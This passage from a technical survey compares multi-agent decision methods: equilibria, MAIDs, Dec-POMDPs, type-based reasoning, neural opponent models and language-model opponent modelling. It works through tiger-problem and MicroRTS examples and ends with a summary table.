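The one-step chase from earlier sections, in which the chaser earns 50 for a capture and loses 5 otherwise, shows when an equilibrium is the better choice. Suppose the fugitive's payoff is the negative of the chaser's. In equilibrium, both choose north or south with equal probability, and the chaser's expected payoff is 22.5 whatever the fugitive does.

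The chaser can earn more by exploiting a habit, as it did earlier after learning that the fugitive usually went north. But if the fugitive learns that the chaser always goes north, it will always go south, and the chaser will lose 5 every time. An equilibrium strategy is therefore useful against a rival that adapts quickly or has left no evidence of its habits. The guarantee holds only if the payoffs are exactly opposed.

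MAIDs are most practical for a few decisions with clear payoffs. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) solves a MAID in which an agent tries to deter an adversary from an aggressive operation. Someone designing the rules of the game can use the same diagram to calculate the effect of imposing a different policy on one agent. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) extends MAIDs to agents that are uncertain about the game and each other's beliefs. Long interactions remain difficult because a MAID, like an I-DID, needs a new set of nodes for each step.

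### Decentralised POMDPs for teams

If one designer controls all the agents and they share a reward, there is no need to guess what a partner will do. The designer can choose everyone's policy in advance. A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) represents this problem. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) writes the goal as finding the joint policy

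$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_n} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s^t, a_1^t, \ldots, a_n^t)\right],$$

where each agent chooses its action from its own history of actions and observations. $R$ is the common reward, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight.

A Dec-POMDP planner avoids the failure described in the previous section, in which two agents each collected a reward alone instead of meeting for a larger one. It compares the agents' joint plans and chooses the one in which they meet.

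The number of joint plans grows very quickly. In the cooperative tiger problem, each agent has 2,187 three-step policy trees, so two agents have about 4.8 million pairs. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) uses symmetry to reduce this number. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number of agents following each policy matters. This roughly halves the number of joint plans for two agents, and for ten agents with 27 two-step trees each, it reduces the number from about 2 × 10¹⁴ to 254 million.

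A problem's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) found that two much larger benchmarks, in which agents push boxes or control Mars rovers, were easier than the cooperative tiger problem. Agents can do well in the larger problems by reacting to their current observations, whereas in the tiger problem they have to remember earlier growls. The paper's algorithm limits each agent to a fixed number of memory states, and its running time and memory use grow polynomially with the size of each agent's problem.

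Other solution methods also give up something for speed. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) describes one family that searches for compact policies but often gets stuck at poor solutions. A second family improves one agent's policy at a time, much like repeated best-response planning, and does not guarantee the best joint plan. The paper deals with the special case where actions and observations have no randomness, such as robots navigating a forest.

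A Dec-POMDP is unsuitable if the designer cannot choose the partner's policy. It is also a poor match for some cooperative problems. Zeng and Doshi excluded Dec-POMDP methods as a baseline for a two-agent cooperative machine maintenance problem because the agents had no common initial belief.

### Type-based reasoning

Type-based methods keep a library of complete behaviours, called types, and work out which one the other agent is following. They give each type a weight and update the weights much as a model node does with its candidates. The survey includes interactive POMDPs among its examples of type-based reasoning.

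The methods usually differ in the information available to the agent and in how it plans. Of the 18 entries in the survey's table of type-based work, 14 assume that the agent sees the full state and everyone's actions, so it doesn't need to infer *j*'s actions from a sound such as a creak. It can also plan by simulation instead of solving a diagram. Barrett and colleagues' planner simulates many possible continuations of the game, drawing a type for each other agent at the start of each one. This worked well in a pursuit game even when the true type was missing from the library, as long as the library contained a similar one.

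The approach is common in ad hoc teamwork, where an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the usual assumptions: the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the learner does not control its teammates, and the teammates are cooperative. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* relaxes the last assumption slightly by letting the teammates' rewards differ. *RecBayes* (2025) applies the approach to large, partially observable problems and tests whether an agent can identify which team it has joined, which task the team is doing, or both.

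Some systems pick a single type instead of weighting several. In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model uses written descriptions of the types to classify a teammate, and the agent then plays its prepared best response to the chosen type.

Committing to one type can reduce reward when the evidence is mixed. In the earlier example, *i* is 92% sure that the tiger is on the left, has two steps remaining and does not know whether *j* is the listener or the opener. If the opener has a weight of 0.55, an agent that assumes *j* is the opener opens the right-hand door at once and has an expected total reward of 0.2. An agent that plans against both candidates listens first and opens that door only if the sounds support it, which raises the expected total to 1.0.

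### Neural opponent models

A neural opponent model replaces the list of behaviours with an embedding, a short list of numbers that a network computes from what the agent has seen of its opponent. Researchers usually train this network so that the embedding helps predict the opponent's next action. A second network chooses the agent's action based on the embedding and the agent's own observation. Reinforcement learning adjusts this second network over many games to make actions that lead to higher rewards more likely.

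The closest neural counterpart to a model node is a 2016 design by He and colleagues, which the survey also describes. Several "expert" networks each estimate the value of *i*'s actions against one type of opponent, and a "gating" network sets each expert's weight.

These methods can handle images, continuous positions and long games without written tables for the environment. They need a simulator or a very large number of games, as well as training opponents that resemble the ones the agent will meet. They output an action and an embedding. An embedding such as (0.7, −1.2) has no stated meaning, so a person cannot check it as they can check a forecast that *j* will listen with probability 0.6.

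*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two further weaknesses in a popular group of these methods. They assume that the agent can see its opponent's full record of play during the game, so they would not work for the tiger problem, where *i* never hears *j*'s growls. They also assume that actions always reveal intentions. Two fugitives heading for different safe houses may both fly north at first, so an embedding that predicts their next move perfectly may not distinguish them. Some networks avoid the first problem. For example, the 2021 network by Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht uses only the agent's own information during play.

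An agent trained against many opponents may learn a good general strategy without modelling any of them, so adding a separate network to model opponents is not always worthwhile. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) studies when it is worthwhile for reinforcement learning under partial observability.

### Language models that build a graph of the opponent

Language models can predict opponents in games that nobody has written down as tables, but their reasoning is often hard to follow or control. In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make this reasoning more explicit by having the model draw a graph of how the opponent decides. They tested this with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in three games. In one, five players each choose a number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 80% of the average wins.

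The graph starts with an arrow from every observation to the opponent's action. After each round, the program updates it:

1. The language model writes an explanation of the opponent's latest action.
2. A second request extracts intermediate steps from the explanation, such as "the opponent's estimate of the current average".
3. The program merges steps that mean the same thing and counts how often each one has come up.
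4. It keeps only the most frequent steps. In the published examples, it keeps two.

To predict the next action, the language model works through the graph from the observations to the action. At each node it receives the values of the preceding nodes and some similar examples from earlier rounds. The program saves an example only if the final prediction was correct, but faulty reasoning can also lead to a correct prediction.

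In the number game, a player using the method won 53% of rounds on average, compared with 45% for the best alternative, which reasons at several levels about what the other players think. Players with identical strategies would each win about 20–30%, since ties count as wins. In an auction game where players bid for the water they need to survive, a player using the method lasted an average of 7.8 rounds, compared with 7.1 for the same alternative.

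Cao and colleagues also added the parts one at a time in the number game, against opponents prompted to reason step by step. The error is the average gap between the predicted and actual numbers, as a percentage of the actual number.

| Version | Prediction error | Share of rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With arrows from observations to action | 30.4% | 0.19 |
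| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With rarely used steps removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With saved examples (full method) | 25.3% | 0.61 |

The intermediate steps reduced the error by only about three percentage points, but the win rate rose from 0.19 to 0.51. Better forecasts may have mattered most in close rounds, or the extra reasoning may have helped the model choose its own number. The experiment does not separate these explanations. The gains in the last two rows could also be due to chance, because each evaluation had only 50 rounds, which gives a win rate near 0.5 a standard error of about 0.07.

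Like a model node, the graph is an explicit model of *j* that the program updates during play and a person can read. Other agents can also use it. When a much smaller language model, LLaMA-3-8B, used a graph and examples that GPT-4o had built, its win rate rose from 0.07 to 0.31.

However, the method keeps one evolving explanation instead of several weighted candidates, and it predicts a single action. Suppose that in the auction the highest rival bid will be 40 with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4. A player who relies on a forecast of 40 would bid 41 and lose two times in five. A player who will die without water today should bid 81, but needs the full distribution to see why. The counts in the graph can't be used as these probabilities, because they record how often the language model proposed an idea, not how well the idea predicted the opponent.

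Cao and colleagues also caution that the arrows are inferred dependencies, not verified causes, although the method borrows its structure from causal models. Building the graph also used far more tokens (pieces of text the model reads or writes) than the multi-level alternative, about 97,000 per number game compared with 25,000. Using a finished graph took 36,000.

### Language models that choose from a list of strategies

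Strategy-augmented planning is closer to type-based reasoning. *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) develops it for MicroRTS, a simple real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight on a grid. Each strategy has six features, including the number of workers, when to build barracks and whether to attack or defend. If any mix of the four unit types is allowed, there are 1,260 possible strategies, few enough for a program to check them all.

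Before play, a language model wrote 50 strategies. Xu and colleagues played 30 of them against each other and used the 900 results to train a small network that predicts the probability of one strategy beating another. During a game, the language model receives a summary of the opponent's actions and names the strategy that fits them. The program finds the strategy with the highest predicted chance of beating it, and the language model turns that strategy into a plan. This repeats at regular intervals.

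Against the four kinds of opponent that both methods faced, Xu and colleagues' new method had a win rate of 96%, compared with 65% for the best version that planned without naming a strategy. Xu and colleagues report overall averages of 97% and 52% and describe the difference as an 85% improvement, but those averages cover different opponents. The 52% includes the weaker method's games against the new method, all of which it lost.

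Hand-written advice on turning strategies into plans contributed more than the network did. Against opponents following one of the 50 strategies, the full method won 92.5% of games. It won 85% without the network and 55% without the advice, so the method still depends on an expert. It also needs a new network for each map.

The 20 strategies that Xu and colleagues kept out of training came from the same language model and the same six features as the other 30, so they are a mild test of how the method handles an unknown opponent. Games against 13 independently written programs are better evidence. In those games, the method performed broadly as well as two reinforcement-learning agents, better against some programs and slightly worse against others.

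The list of strategies corresponds to the candidates in a model node, and the network quickly estimates how well each response would do. But the program doesn't assign a weight to each strategy, and it responds to one named strategy as if the identification were certain. With weights, it could choose the response with the highest average chance of winning. The features are also too coarse to predict individual moves, and the tests used maps on which both players see everything.

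Asking a language model for probabilities would not necessarily fill this gap. The probabilities would have to be calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. In the hide-and-seek experiments in the previous section, several models' forecasts were less accurate than a constant forecast of 0.5. An I-DID does not guarantee calibration either, because the quality of its forecast depends on its candidates and their initial weights. But it keeps the candidates separate and updates their weights by an explicit rule.

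### Choosing a method

The size limits in the table are rough guides based on the experiments above.

| Method | Problem size | Knowledge or data needed | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-DID | About five actions and up to eight steps, usually two agents | Rules of the environment, *i*'s rewards, and candidate behaviours or records of *j* | Probability of each of *j*'s actions, and the candidates behind it |
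| MAID or other equilibrium method | A few decisions per agent | Rules and every agent's payoffs, but no records | Every agent's strategy, if all play the equilibrium |
| Dec-POMDP | Small if agents need long memories, larger if they can simply react | Rules, a shared reward and control of every agent | The joint plan |
| Type-based reasoning | Larger and longer games, especially if actions are visible | A library of likely behaviours and a way to simulate play | Weight of each type |
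| Neural opponent model | Large state spaces and long games | A simulator, many games and varied training opponents | Little beyond the chosen actions |
| Language model with a graph | Games that are easy to describe in words, with few decisions | A few games against similar opponents | A written account of *j*'s reasoning, without probabilities |
| Language model with a strategy list | Long games with a small set of broad strategies | A simulator, several hundred test games and expert advice | The strategy attributed to *j* and the chosen response |
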